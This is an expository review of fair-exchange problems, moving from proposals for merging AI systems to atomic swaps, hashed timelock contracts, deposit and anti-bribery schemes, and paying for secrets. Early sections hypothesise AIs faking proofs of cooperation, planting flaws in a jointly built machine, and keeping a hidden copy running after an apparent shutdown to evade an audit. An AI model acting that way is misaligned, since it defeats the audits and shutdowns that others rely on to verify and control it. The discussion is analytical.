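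Suppose a hidden flaw in the machine would let B take everything the two AIs hand over, leaving A with 0. A should then go ahead only if it is more than 83 per cent confident that the machine has no such flaw, the same confidence it previously needed in B. The advantage of using a machine is that A can raise its confidence by inspecting and testing it.

No one knows how well such inspection would work. Dai acknowledged that he was assuming the technology existed. His formal model makes the same assumption, since its construction service builds every machine exactly to specification and neither player can tamper with it. The commenter who raised the atomic-transfer objection doubted that joint construction would be feasible for minds so far apart that light takes a long time to travel between them, since they would struggle to monitor the same site.

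### Values handshakes and the later debate

The idea reached a wider audience through the blogger Scott Alexander, who called it a "values handshake" in his 2018 essay *The Hour I First Believed*. He imagined an AI that wants paperclips meeting an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. If both know that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they can avoid the war by merging into one AI that values the two items in a 60–40 mix. The merged AI could use each resource for whichever item it suited best, and would show a united front to any third power.

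Alexander wrote about superintelligences that trust each other, so he did not need to solve the transfer problem. He also had each AI rewrite its own programming to match the agreed successor, which is closer to Dai's minds that rewrite themselves than to Dai's joint machine. Each AI keeps physical control of its resources throughout, and the first to rewrite itself has to rely on the other to do the same.

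Around the same time, a forum contributor who had worked on the merge game argued that any conflict consists of bargaining over which outcome to aim for and enforcing the outcome chosen. The contributor considered bargaining unsolved but thought enforcement would be easy enough for AIs, because most of the mechanisms one can imagine lead to the same set of results. The merge game supports the claim that the mechanisms are equivalent. But equivalence shows only that AIs able to use one mechanism could achieve the same things with another, and AIs might be unable to use any of them.

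In a debate with a more sceptical participant, the contributor described the merger in four steps. The AIs would agree on a design, build the new AI in a place both could monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and shut down. Neither would have to prove that it was rational, because the process could ensure that any departure from the plan by one AI would help the other.

Gradual transfer had already come up in 2009, and the commenter who raised the atomic-transfer objection saw little value in it. If the AIs could transfer each portion without risk, they could also transfer everything at once, and if they could not, they would still risk losing a portion. Some assets, such as privileges granted by outsiders, also cannot be divided. This is mostly right, but with small portions the AIs may discover an accidental fault in the machine after handing over a tenth of their resources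 instead of all of them. They would not discover a flaw that B had planted, since B would wait for the last portion before exploiting it.

The sceptic in the later debate distrusted the whole process, saying that almost every business deal had involved some cheating, by a new method each time. The sceptic added that one AI might refuse to shut down when the other did, and that a superintelligence that could prove it would always cooperate could also fake such a proof. The last argument is strong against any scheme that depends on knowing B's character, but the fallback rule does not depend on that. If the rule works, B hands over because 120 is more than 100, whether or not B is honest. The argument is stronger against the machine, since an AI clever enough to fake a proof about itself might also be clever enough to hide something in a design that A has inspected.

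It also applies to the handover. The machine has to decide whether B has transferred everything, and it can't tell by examining its own code. A contributor to the forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?* makes a similar point about audits. One AI might use detailed logs to convince another that it is running a certain program, but the logs would not show that it was running nothing else. To rule that out, the auditor would need to know how much computing power the other AI had. In a merger, B could hand over everything A knew about, shut down the copy of itself that A was watching, and leave another copy running on machines A had never found. The joint machine would then treat the merger as complete, and the fallback rule would never take effect.

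## Atomic swaps and hashed timelock contracts, 2013 to 2018

The commenter who asked in 2009 for a secure atomic transfer between AIs could not see how one was possible. Within a few years, cryptocurrency users found a way to do it for coins. In an atomic swap, two parties exchange assets on two ledgers so that either both transfers happen or neither does. No company or referee holds the assets during the swap, but both parties must rely on the ledgers.

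### Locks that open with a secret

A hash function turns any input into a short number, called its hash. A computer can hash an input almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given hash. Alice can therefore choose a long random number, keep it secret and publish its hash. Bob cannot work out the secret from the hash, but if he ever sees the secret, he can hash it to check that it matches.

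A timelock is a rule that takes effect at a set time, such as one that lets Alice take back a deposit after noon on Wednesday. A hashed timelock contract, or HTLC, combines a hashlock with a timelock. It is a small program on a ledger that holds an asset, pays it to a named recipient who shows the secret before a deadline, and otherwise returns it to the giver. Herlihy (2018), in *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*, assumes that nobody, including the contract's creator, can remove it or change its terms once it is published.

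### TierNolan's two-party swap

Shlomovits and Leiba (2020), in *JugglingSwap*, credit the first successful atomic swap to a forum user called TierNolan. Herlihy believed the idea came from an online discussion in 2016, but *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* (2022) dates TierNolan's version to 2013. The earlier date is much more likely, because Nolan (2014), in *BIP Draft*, proposed a standard for such swaps to Bitcoin's developers and mentioned a previous version.

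Suppose Alice wants to exchange a bitcoin for some of Bob's litecoins, which exist on a different ledger. They start at noon on Monday.

1. At noon, Alice picks a secret number and locks her bitcoin under its hash. Bob can claim the bitcoin by showing the secret before noon on Wednesday, 48 hours later. After that, Alice can take it back.
2. At 2 pm, Bob sees Alice's lock on the Bitcoin ledger. He locks his litecoins under the same hash, although he does not know the secret. His deadline is noon on Tuesday, 24 hours after the start.
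3. At 4 pm, Alice claims the litecoins by showing the secret to the Litecoin ledger, where anyone can read it.
4. At 6 pm, Bob copies the secret from the Litecoin ledger and uses it to claim the bitcoin.

Alice cannot take the litecoins without publishing the number that Bob needs, so from then on he needs nothing more from her. Bitcoin Wiki's *Atomic swap* goes through what happens if the process halts at each stage:

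| Who stops, and when | What happens |
|---|---|
| Alice, before locking her bitcoin | Nothing has moved |
| Bob, before locking his litecoins | Alice takes back her bitcoin on Wednesday |
| Alice, before claiming the litecoins | Bob takes back his litecoins on Tuesday and Alice her bitcoin on Wednesday |
| Bob, before claiming the bitcoin | Alice keeps the litecoins and takes back her bitcoin on Wednesday |

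Bob takes a loss in the last row, the only row where anyone does, and he could have prevented it by claiming the bitcoin. In the running example, whoever moved last gained 60 by not delivering. Here Bob moves last, but his last step is to collect his own payment.

Bob's lock must expire before Alice's. If Alice's expired on Tuesday and Bob's on Wednesday, Alice could take back her bitcoin on Tuesday afternoon and then use the secret to claim the litecoins. Bob would learn the secret too late to claim the bitcoin. Herlihy points out that equal deadlines are nearly as bad, because Alice could claim at the last moment and leave Bob no time to respond. With the proper deadlines, Bob has 24 hours to claim the bitcoin even if Alice waits until just before noon on Tuesday, though she can use the wait to decide whether she still wants the deal.

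Alice also takes a risk if she waits. If she reveals the secret at 11.55 and the Litecoin ledger does not record her claim before noon, Bob can take back his litecoins and use the secret to claim her bitcoin, which could leave her with neither. Bitcoin Wiki therefore advises both parties to finish long before the deadlines.

In TierNolan's original version, the refund was a separate transaction from the lock. Alice prepared one transaction to lock her bitcoin and another to return it to her after 48 hours, and she got Bob to sign the refund before she published the lock. Otherwise Bob could have refused to sign later and left her bitcoin stuck. Each lock also required the recipient's signature, so a stranger who read the secret on the ledger could not use it to take the coins. An HTLC builds the refund into the lock, but the exchange is otherwise much the same. *Towards Secure Decentralized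 Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) still describes the basic swap as two HTLCs.

### Why copying does not spoil the swap

An owner who gives away a coin's private key still has a copy of it. An atomic swap avoids this problem by recording payments on the ledgers, which Shlomovits and Leiba compare to cutting instead of copying. Alice and Bob copy only a random number, which has no value except for opening the locks. But a buyer could use the same kind of lock to pay for a valuable secret.

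Their own protocol shows that gradual release can work for coins if no one ever holds a whole key. Alice, Bob and a service provider create an address on each ledger that can make payments only with three key shares, one from each of them. Alice and Bob each deposit their coins at one of the addresses, then reveal their key share for that address to the other, one small segment at a time. At the end, Bob has two of the three shares for Alice's coins and needs only the provider's help to withdraw them. Alice still knows her own share but cannot move the coins without Bob's. The drawback is that Alice and Bob depend on the provider as well as the ledgers.

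### A three-party cycle

Herlihy extended the two-party swap to any number of parties and worked out when such a swap is possible. In his example, Carol wants to sell her Cadillac, whose title is recorded on a state blockchain, for bitcoins. Alice wants the car but has only alt-coins, another cryptocurrency, and Bob will trade bitcoins for alt-coins. So Alice pays Bob, Bob pays Carol, and Carol transfers the title to Alice.

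Herlihy uses Δ for a period that is always long enough for one party to publish a contract, or claim an asset from one, and for another party to notice. Suppose Δ is one hour and the three parties start at noon. Alice picks the secret, and all three lock their assets under its hash.

| Asset | Lock visible by | Latest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's alt-coins, for Bob | 1 pm | 6 pm |
| Bob's bitcoins, for Carol | 2 pm | 5 pm |
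| Carol's car title, for Alice | 3 pm | 4 pm |

Alice has to lock her asset first. Everyone else locks an asset only after seeing the lock on the one they are due to receive. If Carol locked the title before Bob locked his bitcoins, Alice could take the car before there was anything for Carol to claim.

The claims then go round the cycle in the opposite direction. Alice claims the title by 4 pm, which reveals the secret to Carol. Carol claims the bitcoins by 5 pm, which reveals the secret to Bob. Bob then claims the alt-coins by 6 pm. Carol and Bob each have at least an hour between the deadline for the asset they give and the deadline for the asset they receive.

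If anyone stops while the parties are still locking assets, all the locks expire and everyone gets a refund. If Carol stops after Alice has claimed the title, the swap is only partly completed, and only Carol ends up worse off. She loses the car and gets nothing, while Bob takes back his bitcoins. Alice can also recover her alt-coins, unless Bob has found the secret on the title ledger and claimed them.

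### What Herlihy guarantees

Partial results like this are compatible with Herlihy's definition of "atomic", which is more precise than "completely or not at all". He sorts what can happen to each party into five outcomes:

- Deal: the party gives and receives everything agreed.
- No deal: it gives nothing and receives nothing.
- Discount: it receives everything but gives less than it agreed to.
- Free ride: it receives something and gives nothing.
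- Underwater: it gives something but does not receive everything it was promised.

Herlihy proves that no party who follows the protocol ends up underwater, even if all the others conspire. He also proves that no group can do better by breaking the protocol together, provided everyone else follows it. Unlike Pagnia and colleagues, he accepts outcomes in which an honest party gets a free ride.

The guarantee that a party will end up "no worse off" has limits. Herlihy excludes the inconvenience of having assets temporarily locked up, which a hostile partner can cause on purpose. He also considers the assets themselves, not their market value, so a party who gets a refund after prices have moved counts as no worse off. The guarantee only protects parties who follow the protocol, which includes claiming on time. If Bob's computer crashes at 4.30 pm and stays off until 7 pm, he has broken the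 protocol unintentionally and can lose his bitcoins without getting any alt-coins.

### Why everyone must be reachable

Herlihy represents a swap as a directed graph, with a point for each party and an arrow for each transfer. A protocol that protects honest parties also prevents profitable cheating if and only if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from each party to every other.

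Suppose Alice and Bob agree to swap coins, and Bob also promises a coin to Dave, who gives nothing in return. There is an arrow from Bob to Dave but no route back. Alice and Bob can complete their own swap and leave Dave out, which saves Bob a coin and leaves Alice no worse off. Herlihy notes that nobody would propose such a swap in practice.

In a strongly connected graph, a group that withholds a payment eventually hurts itself. The honest party it failed to pay will not pay anyone else, because it would then have paid without receiving everything it was promised. The next honest party therefore goes unpaid too, and so on along the arrows until the shortfall reaches the group. The group also cannot be paid without paying. If an honest party has paid it, that party must have received everything it was promised, and so must whoever paid that party. Tracing the payments back in this way leads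 to one that the group made.

This argument assumes that every transfer appears on some ledger. Herlihy gives the example of Carol responding to Alice's secret by having a drone drop the Cadillac in Alice's driveway, without recording the transfer anywhere, so no lock controls the delivery. In the standard version, the locks control the car's title, but they can't make Carol hand over the car.

### Leaders and deadlines

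Alice is the leader in the three-party example, because she creates the secret and locks her asset before seeing any other lock. The other two parties are followers. Every cycle in the graph needs at least one leader, since otherwise each party would wait for the one before it and nobody would start.

*Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps with Improved Space and Local Time Complexity* (Imoto, Sudo and colleagues, 2019) describes a swap that needs two leaders, in which three parties each want to swap with both of the others. If only one party leads, the other two wait for each other forever. Finding the smallest set of leaders is computationally hard for large graphs, but a fast method finds a set at most twice that size.

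With one leader, the deadline for each transfer is

(longest route in the graph + longest route from the recipient to the leader + 1) × Δ.

In the three-party cycle, the longest route has three steps, all the way round. Bob is two steps from Alice, so the deadline for his alt-coins is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 hours after the start. Carol's deadline is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 hours, and Alice's is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 hours. In a single cycle of ten parties, the deadlines run from 11 to 20 hours. The leader has to lock an asset for the longest time, which grows in proportion to the number of parties.

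Simple deadlines no longer work if there are two or more leaders. Each follower needs the deadline for what it receives to be later than the deadline for what it gives. This is impossible if the followers form a cycle, because each deadline would have to be later than itself. A leader normally breaks the cycle because it already knows the secret, but it does not know the other leaders' secrets, so for those it needs the same order of deadlines as a follower.

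Herlihy's solution makes the deadline depend on the route a secret has taken. Each contract requires the secrets of all the leaders. Whoever passes on a secret adds a signature to it, and each additional signature extends the deadline by Δ. A party who learns a secret just before the deadline can therefore add a signature and still have time to use it. However, every contract must store the whole graph, so the total storage grows with the square of the number of transfers. Imoto and colleagues reduced this storage by counting signatures without checking the route. *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps* (2024) proved that ordinary HTLCs, which lack these signatures, are enough only for a restricted class of graphs when each party has at most one secret.

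### The ledgers as the trusted third party

The two-party swap is consistent with Even and Yacobi's 1980 impossibility proof because Alice and Bob do not rely on messages alone. Each ledger acts as a trusted third party: it holds an asset, checks the secret, shows it to the other party and enforces a deadline. Herlihy accepts that without blockchains, fair exchange needs a third party that is at least partly trusted, and Shlomovits and Leiba describe the blockchain in early swaps as a "decentralized trusted party".

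The last-message argument fails here because Alice can collect the litecoins only by sending her secret to the ledger, which makes it public. Her claim works like the buyer's signature in Torabi Dashti and Mauw's property sale, with the ledger in place of the city hall and a deadline so that Bob does not have to wait for ever.

The two ledgers do not need to be connected, because Alice and Bob carry the secret from one to the other. But the people who run both ledgers have to be honest. Suppose Bob controls most of the computers that run the Litecoin ledger. When Alice claims the litecoins, Bob learns the secret from her claim but keeps the claim out of the record until noon on Tuesday. He then takes back his litecoins and uses the secret to claim her bitcoin. An AI that controlled either ledger could cheat its partner in much the same way.

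The parties also need to know how long a claim can take to appear on the ledgers. Herlihy assumes that this limit, Δ, is known, which amounts to assuming a synchronous network. Without a limit, no gap between the deadlines would be long enough to protect Bob. Hirai, in *Blockchains as Kripke Models*, analysed the atomic swap with a formal logic and found that it is atomic only under assumptions about timing and about what each party knows. van Glabbeek, Gramoli and Tholoniat (2019) studied the related problem of sending a payment through several escrows, each run by a bank or a smart contract. They designed a protocol that finishes within a limited time even if the participants' clocks disagree somewhat, but proved that no protocol can solve the problem without a known limit on message delays.

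More trust in a third party can partly make up for less certainty about timing. *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* (Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira, 2019) gives two protocols for more complicated trades. One is fully decentralised but needs synchronous communication. The other makes weaker assumptions about timing but needs a ledger that all the parties share.

### Zamyatin and colleagues on communication between ledgers

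Many people in the field nevertheless thought such protocols needed no trust. In *SoK*, a review of how ledgers communicate, Zamyatin, Al-Bassam and colleagues (2019) concluded that ledgers cannot communicate with each other without a trusted third party, "contrary to common beliefs in the blockchain community".

Their proof relates the problem to fair exchange. Avalanche's *Trusted Third Parties*, a teaching page from a blockchain platform, lists the three properties that Zamyatin and colleagues require: the right transactions appear on their ledgers (effectiveness), either all of them appear or none do (atomicity), and this happens eventually (timeliness). Suppose A and B had a protocol with these properties and no third party. They could use one transaction to deliver A's item to B and the other to deliver B's item to A. Atomicity would make the exchange strongly fair, and the other two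 properties would ensure that it worked and ended. Since nobody can guarantee a fair exchange without a third party, no such protocol exists.

Atomic swaps are still possible under this result because the third party doesn't have to be a person or a company. *A Survey on Blockchain Interoperability* (2020) explains that it can be decentralised, and that protocols between ledgers use the agreement among each ledger's computers "as an abstraction for a trusted third party". Herlihy therefore agrees with Zamyatin and colleagues about what a swap can do, but he assumes in his model that the ledgers are reliable, while they count that reliability as trust.

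*Horizon* (2021), a design for moving assets between ledgers, gives a simpler reason why trust is necessary. After the first ledger records its transaction, someone has to submit the matching one to the second ledger, and that party may crash or turn dishonest. *Horizon* gives the job to the asset's owner, who has a strong incentive to finish, much as Bob does in the last step of a swap. The owner can still crash, so the design also assumes an insurer who can check both ledgers and pay for the loss. The insurer is a trusted third party, but the owner needs it only after a failure.

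## Stalling, walking away and bribery in atomic swaps, 2019 to 2026

A party who follows the rules of an atomic swap should end up with either the new asset or the old one. But one party may be able to choose which, the other may have to wait a long time to find out, and a crash or a bribe can leave an honest party with neither. From 2019, researchers quantified these weaknesses and proposed remedies, most of which require the parties to put down a deposit.

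### The free option

After Bob locks his litecoins at 2 pm on Monday, he can't withdraw, but Alice has until noon on Tuesday to decide whether to claim them.

Suppose the bitcoin and the litecoins are each worth 10,000 on Monday. By Tuesday morning, the litecoins are equally likely to be worth 10,400 or 9,600, while the bitcoin is still worth 10,000. If the litecoins have risen, Alice claims them and gains 400. If they have fallen, she walks away and avoids losing 400. The right to wait is worth 200 to her on average and costs Bob the same.

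*Atomic Swaptions* (2018) observed that the swap works as an option for Alice. *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps* (Han, Lin and Yu, 2019) showed that the swap is equivalent to an American call option, the right to buy an asset at a fixed price at any time up to a deadline. The buyer of such an option normally pays the seller a fee, called the premium, but Alice pays nothing.

Han and colleagues estimated what she should pay using a standard pricing method that maps out possible price rises and falls and works backwards from the deadline. They applied it to a year of prices up to May 2019. For eight pairs of cryptocurrencies, a one-day option was worth about 1 to 2.3 per cent of the asset's value, compared with about 0.3 per cent for stock indices and ordinary currencies. The largest daily moves in the cryptocurrency pairs were far above average, ranging from 8 to 25 per cent.

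Their remedy is to make Alice lock a premium on Bob's ledger. In one version, Bob keeps it whether or not she completes the deal, as the seller of an ordinary option would. In the other, meant for people who only want to exchange currencies, she gets it back if she completes the deal, and Bob keeps it if she walks away.

The refundable premium has to be larger. If Alice puts down 200 in the example, Bob receives it only when the price falls, so he gets 100 on average for an option worth 200. Alice will also walk away from a loss of 400, because leaving costs her only 200. A premium of 400 fully compensates Bob, and Alice no longer gains by leaving.

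Paying the premium creates a small exchange problem, because Bob could take the money and then refuse to lock his litecoins. *Atomic Swaptions* deals with this by using one atomic swap to exchange the premium for the creation of a second swap. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021) calls adding premiums tricky because it means nesting one all-or-nothing step inside another. The contracts also have to react to events elsewhere on the ledger. Ethereum's contracts can do this, but Han and colleagues would need to add a new instruction to Bitcoin.

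### Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya's model

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya, 2020) showed that Bob can profit from walking away too. In its main example, Alice agrees to pay 2 of her coins for one of Bob's tokens, which is worth 2 coins at the start. The token's price then moves at random, typically by about 10 per cent in an hour or 20 per cent in four hours. Each party values what it receives at 30 per cent more if the swap succeeds, because it wants the other's asset or cares about its reputation. Each also discounts what it receives by about 1 per cent for every hour of waiting.

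Neither party delays a decision on purpose, but the ledgers take hours to confirm each step, so the price can change before the next one. Xu and colleagues work out the best choice at each of the four stages, starting from the end:

1. In the last stage, Bob always claims Alice's coins, because he has nothing to gain by leaving them.
2. Before that, Alice decides whether to claim the token. The 30 per cent bonus makes it worth claiming at any price above 2/1.3, or about 1.54 coins, and the delays lower this to about 1.5. Below that price, she takes back her coins.
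3. Earlier still, Bob decides whether to lock the token. He would rather keep it if its price has risen above about 2.4. If the price has fallen below about 1.2, he expects Alice to walk away and does not bother.
4. At the very start, Alice decides whether to lock her coins. She does so only if the agreed price is between 1.5 and 2.5.

Xu and colleagues plot the success rates but don't list them. If each ledger takes four hours to confirm a step and the price has no trend, their formulas imply that Bob and Alice each leave about one time in six, so roughly two-thirds of the swaps Alice starts go through. The success rate rises if the parties care more about completing the deal or if the token's price tends to rise, and falls if prices are volatile or ledgers are slow. Very impatient parties never start a swap.

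These figures are probably based on prices that are too volatile. A typical move of 10 per cent an hour amounts to nearly 50 per cent a day, whereas the largest daily move in Han and colleagues' data was about 25 per cent. But few traders would value completing an ordinary currency exchange at an extra 30 per cent. For comparison, users of Bisq, a trading platform that requires deposits and uses human arbitrators, told Xu and colleagues that 3 to 5 per cent of its trades fail and go to arbitration, and more when prices are volatile.

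If Alice and Bob each deposit 0.5 coins in the model, and whoever leaves forfeits the deposit to the other, Alice's cut-off falls from about 1.5 to about 1.1. She then completes the swap even if the token loses over 40 per cent of its value. A deposit of nearly 2 coins, almost the full price, would make her complete it however far the token's value fell.

However, Xu and colleagues assume an "oracle", a service that watches both ledgers, holds the deposits and decides who is to blame. They knew of no such service, and it would be another trusted third party. A simpler improvement in their model is to let Bob choose how much to lock after seeing the latest price, which also makes the swap more likely to succeed.

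### Locking up a partner's assets

A party can also harm its partner without profiting, which cryptographers call griefing. Bob can keep Alice's bitcoin locked for 48 hours by never responding, without locking any coins of his own. Alice can keep Bob's litecoins locked for 22 hours by disappearing after he locks them, though her own bitcoin is then stuck for longer.

At 5 per cent interest a year, losing the use of 10,000 for 48 hours costs less than 3. The greater danger is that Alice can't sell her bitcoin if its price collapses during that time. She also loses the fee she paid to lock it, and *Open problems in cross-chain protocols* (2021) warns that this makes moving first unattractive to anyone who trades for a living.

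Xue and Herlihy (2021), in *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions*, required both parties to put down deposits. Suppose Alice puts down 300 and Bob 100, each on the ledger where they expect to be paid. If Bob leaves after Alice has locked her bitcoin, she gets it back at the deadline along with his 100. If Alice leaves after both have locked their coins, each gets the other's deposit, so she loses 200 overall. Her deposit must be larger than Bob's, or she would lose nothing by leaving at that point.

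The deposits can get stuck too, for example if Bob leaves after Alice has put down her 300. Xue and Herlihy accept that they can't remove this risk entirely, but they can make it as small as the parties like by protecting large deposits with smaller ones. If each deposit is 1 per cent of what it protects, an asset worth 1,000,000 needs a deposit of 10,000, which needs one of 100, which needs one of 1. The parties start with the smallest, so at first only 1 is unprotected. Each extra layer adds time and fees.

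Singh, Ribeiro and Mandal (2025) point out in *4-Swap* that even without extra layers, the deposits raise the number of ledger transactions from four to six. In 2022 Nadahalli and colleagues reduced this to five by combining a deposit with the main asset on one of the ledgers. *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* objects that, because of this combination, their method doesn't work for swaps across more than two ledgers. Its own protocol lets either party cancel early instead of waiting for a deadline, but according to Singh and colleagues it can take eight transactions.

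Xue and Herlihy also discuss a proposal to divide each swap into a long series of tiny ones, so that little is locked at once. They note that this works only for assets that are divisible and interchangeable.

### Crashes and a network of witnesses

In an ordinary swap, Bob loses his litecoins and gets nothing if a crash stops him from claiming the bitcoin in time. In *Atomic Commitment Across Blockchains*, Zakhary, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2019) argue that a swap with this flaw is not really atomic, because crashes and delays are normal on real networks.

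They replace the secret and the deadlines with a single recorded decision on a ledger that serves as a witness:

1. Alice and Bob both sign a description of the swap and register it in a contract on the witness ledger.
2. They lock their assets at the same time. Each lock pays the recipient if the witness contract says "redeem" and returns the asset to its owner if it says "refund".
3. Once both locks are in place, either party can send proof of this to the witness contract, which changes to "redeem". Until then, either can ask for a refund instead. The contract can change only once.
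4. Alice and Bob use the witness ledger's record as proof to collect their assets.

If Bob crashes after the decision, he can collect the bitcoin whenever he comes back. The arrangement also solves much of the stalling problem. If Bob never locks his litecoins, Alice can ask for a refund without waiting until Wednesday. Once both locks are in place, Bob can finalise the deal himself, so Alice no longer has a day to watch the price. The arrangement also covers the promised coin that Alice and Bob could leave out of Herlihy's swap, because the contract lets nobody collect anything until every promised asset is locked.

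Herlihy's method takes longer as more parties join, while the witness method takes about the same time for any number. If each step takes an hour, a ring of ten parties needs up to 20 hours with Herlihy's method and about four with the witness method. In 2019, Zakhary and colleagues estimated the witness method's extra fees at about $2.

The bigger drawback is the wait until the decision is safe. Someone who temporarily controlled most of the computing power behind the witness ledger could rewrite its latest entries, so that one version recorded "redeem" and the other "refund". The parties therefore have to wait until such an attack would cost more than the attacker could steal. Zakhary and colleagues estimated that attacking Bitcoin cost $300,000 an hour, during which the network adds about six blocks, or batches of transactions. With $1 million at stake, the parties have to wait for more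 than 1,000,000 × 6/300,000 = 20 blocks, which takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes. At the same price, a $1 billion swap would need more than 20,000 blocks, or about 139 days.

### Bribing the people who record transactions

An attacker may not need to control a ledger if they can bribe its operators. On ledgers such as Bitcoin, people called miners choose which waiting transactions to put in the next block and collect the fees. Bob can therefore cheat Alice by paying the Litecoin miners to ignore her claim until his deadline passes. He also gets her bitcoin, because her secret is already visible in the waiting claim. Alice could similarly bribe the Bitcoin miners to ignore Bob's claim until Wednesday.

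Suppose Alice's claim carries a fee of 1 and Bob offers 1,000 to whoever records his refund after the deadline. A miner with 5 per cent of the computing power has a 5 per cent chance of earning the 1,000, so the bribe is worth 50 to that miner if the other miners also ignore the claim. If any miner records the claim, the attack fails. Otherwise, Bob gets both assets, worth 20,000, for a bribe of 1,000.

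MAD-HTLC, which Tsabary and colleagues published in 2021, deters bribery by letting miners take the briber's money. As Singh and colleagues explain, the payer adds a deposit to the lock and needs a second secret to get a refund. Anyone who knows both secrets can take everything. If Bob locks 10,000 in litecoins with a deposit of 1,000, then bribes the miners to choose his refund over Alice's claim, the two competing transactions reveal both secrets to the miners, who will take the whole 11,000 instead of his bribe.

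The miners can still bribe Bob. In an honest swap, he gives up the litecoins and gets back only his deposit of 1,000. A miner who has seen Alice's secret could offer Bob 2,000 for his own secret, take the 11,000 and keep 9,000 after paying him, leaving Alice without her litecoins. Wadhwa and colleagues described this reverse bribery in 2022 and proposed a remedy, He-HTLC, which destroys part of the money that miners seize. If miners could keep only 1,000 of the 11,000, they could offer Bob no more than he would get by being honest.

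He-HTLC handles a payment on one ledger, but combining two secure payments does not always produce a secure swap. *Rapidash*, which Chung and colleagues first published in 2022, gives an example where the obvious combination fails, then builds a swap that works. A group of traders and miners cannot gain by cheating in this swap unless it controls all the mining power. This holds only without outside incentives, so it does not cover someone who would profit elsewhere from wrecking the swap. Singh and colleagues add that one party can still stall after the other has locked its assets.

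### What 4-Swap proves

Singh and colleagues wanted to prevent both stalling and ordinary bribery without using more transactions than the original swap. Their protocol begins away from the ledgers. Alice and Bob prepare two locks, each of which combines one party's coins with the other's deposit. Each signs the lock on their own coins and gives it to the other, who alone can publish it. The four ledger transactions are then:

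1. Alice publishes the lock that holds Bob's litecoins and her deposit.
2. Bob publishes the lock that holds Alice's bitcoin and his deposit.
3. Alice uses her secret to claim the litecoins and her deposit.
4. Bob uses the same secret to claim the bitcoin and his deposit.

Alice normally has to wait a set period before she can claim the litecoins. If she has not given Bob a signed lock on her bitcoin, he can take his litecoins back during this period. If he has her lock and does nothing, she can claim his litecoins when the period ends. As in Xue and Herlihy's protocol, Alice puts down the larger deposit, so she loses money if she leaves after both locks are in place.

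To prevent bribery, Singh and colleagues adapt MAD-HTLC's method. Each party adds another deposit to their own coins, and miners who see a claim competing with a refund can seize everything in the locks. The table gives Singh and colleagues' comparison of *4-Swap* with earlier protocols by the number of transactions in the worst case.

| Protocol | Prevents stalling | Prevents bribery | Prevents reverse bribery | Transactions |
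|---|---|---|---|---|
| TierNolan's original swap | No | No | No | 4 |
| Xue and Herlihy | Yes | No | No | 6 |
| Nadahalli and colleagues | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| *Rapidash* | No | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| *4-Swap* | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |

In their main theorem, Singh and colleagues prove that following the protocol is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that at every point, neither the parties nor the miners can gain by departing from it, given that everyone else will act in their own interest from then on. They assume that everyone cares only about their own gain and can see both ledgers, including pending transactions. They also assume a shared clock and reliable message times, and do not cover reverse bribery. They think they could prevent that too with five transactions in a normal swap and six at worst, but do not know whether four would be enough.

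The proof also assumes that losing any part of a deposit hurts a party more than the exchange is worth to them, so the theorem doesn't cover large price changes. If Alice would lose 200 by leaving and the litecoins have fallen in value by 400, she does better by leaving. The deposits therefore limit her free option but don't remove it.

The assumption about message times matters because if Bob's computer fails just after Alice publishes the lock on his litecoins, she can claim them before he has locked her bitcoin. The assumption of self-interest matters because a spiteful Bob could answer Alice's claim with a competing refund. Miners could then seize the assets on both ledgers, and both Alice and Bob would lose everything they had locked.

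### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit compensates the victim if the other party fails to deliver, but it does not force delivery. Pagnia and colleagues rank such compensation as a weaker form of fairness than delivery. To deter a self-interested party, the deposit must exceed what that party could gain by defecting. A small deposit is enough if the gain is a slightly better price. A trader who could profit from a 25 per cent fall in a day would have to deposit at least that much, and one who could steal the whole asset would have to deposit more than its full value.

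One proposal calls for deposits at least as large as the assets being traded. Xu and colleagues object that someone who wanted to exchange everything they owned could exchange only about half at a time.

In the running example, a deposit of slightly more than 60 would deter B, but A would need 100 to recover its loss if B defected anyway. B has only 100 in total and must hand over all of it in the merger.

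## Selling and swapping secrets, from Bitcoin payments to AI agents, 2011 to 2026

An atomic swap can end in a refund, but nobody can give back a secret, since the recipient would still know it. A buyer also can't inspect a secret before paying, because they would then no longer need to pay.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with John Harrison, the English clockmaker who invented the marine chronometer to win a prize for finding longitude at sea. Once he had shown officials his invention, they had little reason to pay him, and he waited 40 years for his reward.

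### Paying for a key

In 2011 the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed the zero-knowledge contingent payment, in which the buyer pays for a key to an encrypted secret. It relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*, explain it with a buyer, Alice, who is stuck on a Sudoku puzzle, and a seller, Bob, who has solved it:

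1. Bob encrypts his solution with a random key and computes the key's hash.
2. He sends Alice the encrypted solution, the hash and a zero-knowledge proof that the key behind the hash will decrypt the file into a correct solution to her puzzle.
3. Alice checks the proof and locks her payment in an HTLC that opens with the key.
4. Bob publishes the key to collect the payment. Alice copies it from the ledger and decrypts the solution.

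If Bob never publishes the key, Alice gets her money back and is left with a file she can't open, just as if she hadn't paid. Once Bob publishes the key, everyone can see it on the ledger, but only someone who has the encrypted file can use it.

Here Alice is buying the number that opens the lock, which in an atomic swap has no value in itself. Bob reveals it to her when he collects his money.

In 2011, nobody knew how to produce the proof efficiently. *WI Is Not Enough* (Fuchsbauer, 2019) reports that Sean Bowe and Maxwell implemented the idea in 2016, using a newer kind of proof that is short and quick to check.

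### How a buyer could cheat

That kind of proof needs a set of public parameters. A seller who generated them could rig them to prove false statements, so Bowe and Maxwell's program let the buyer generate them. In 2017 Campanelli and colleagues showed that the buyer could also rig them, and learn part of the solution without paying.

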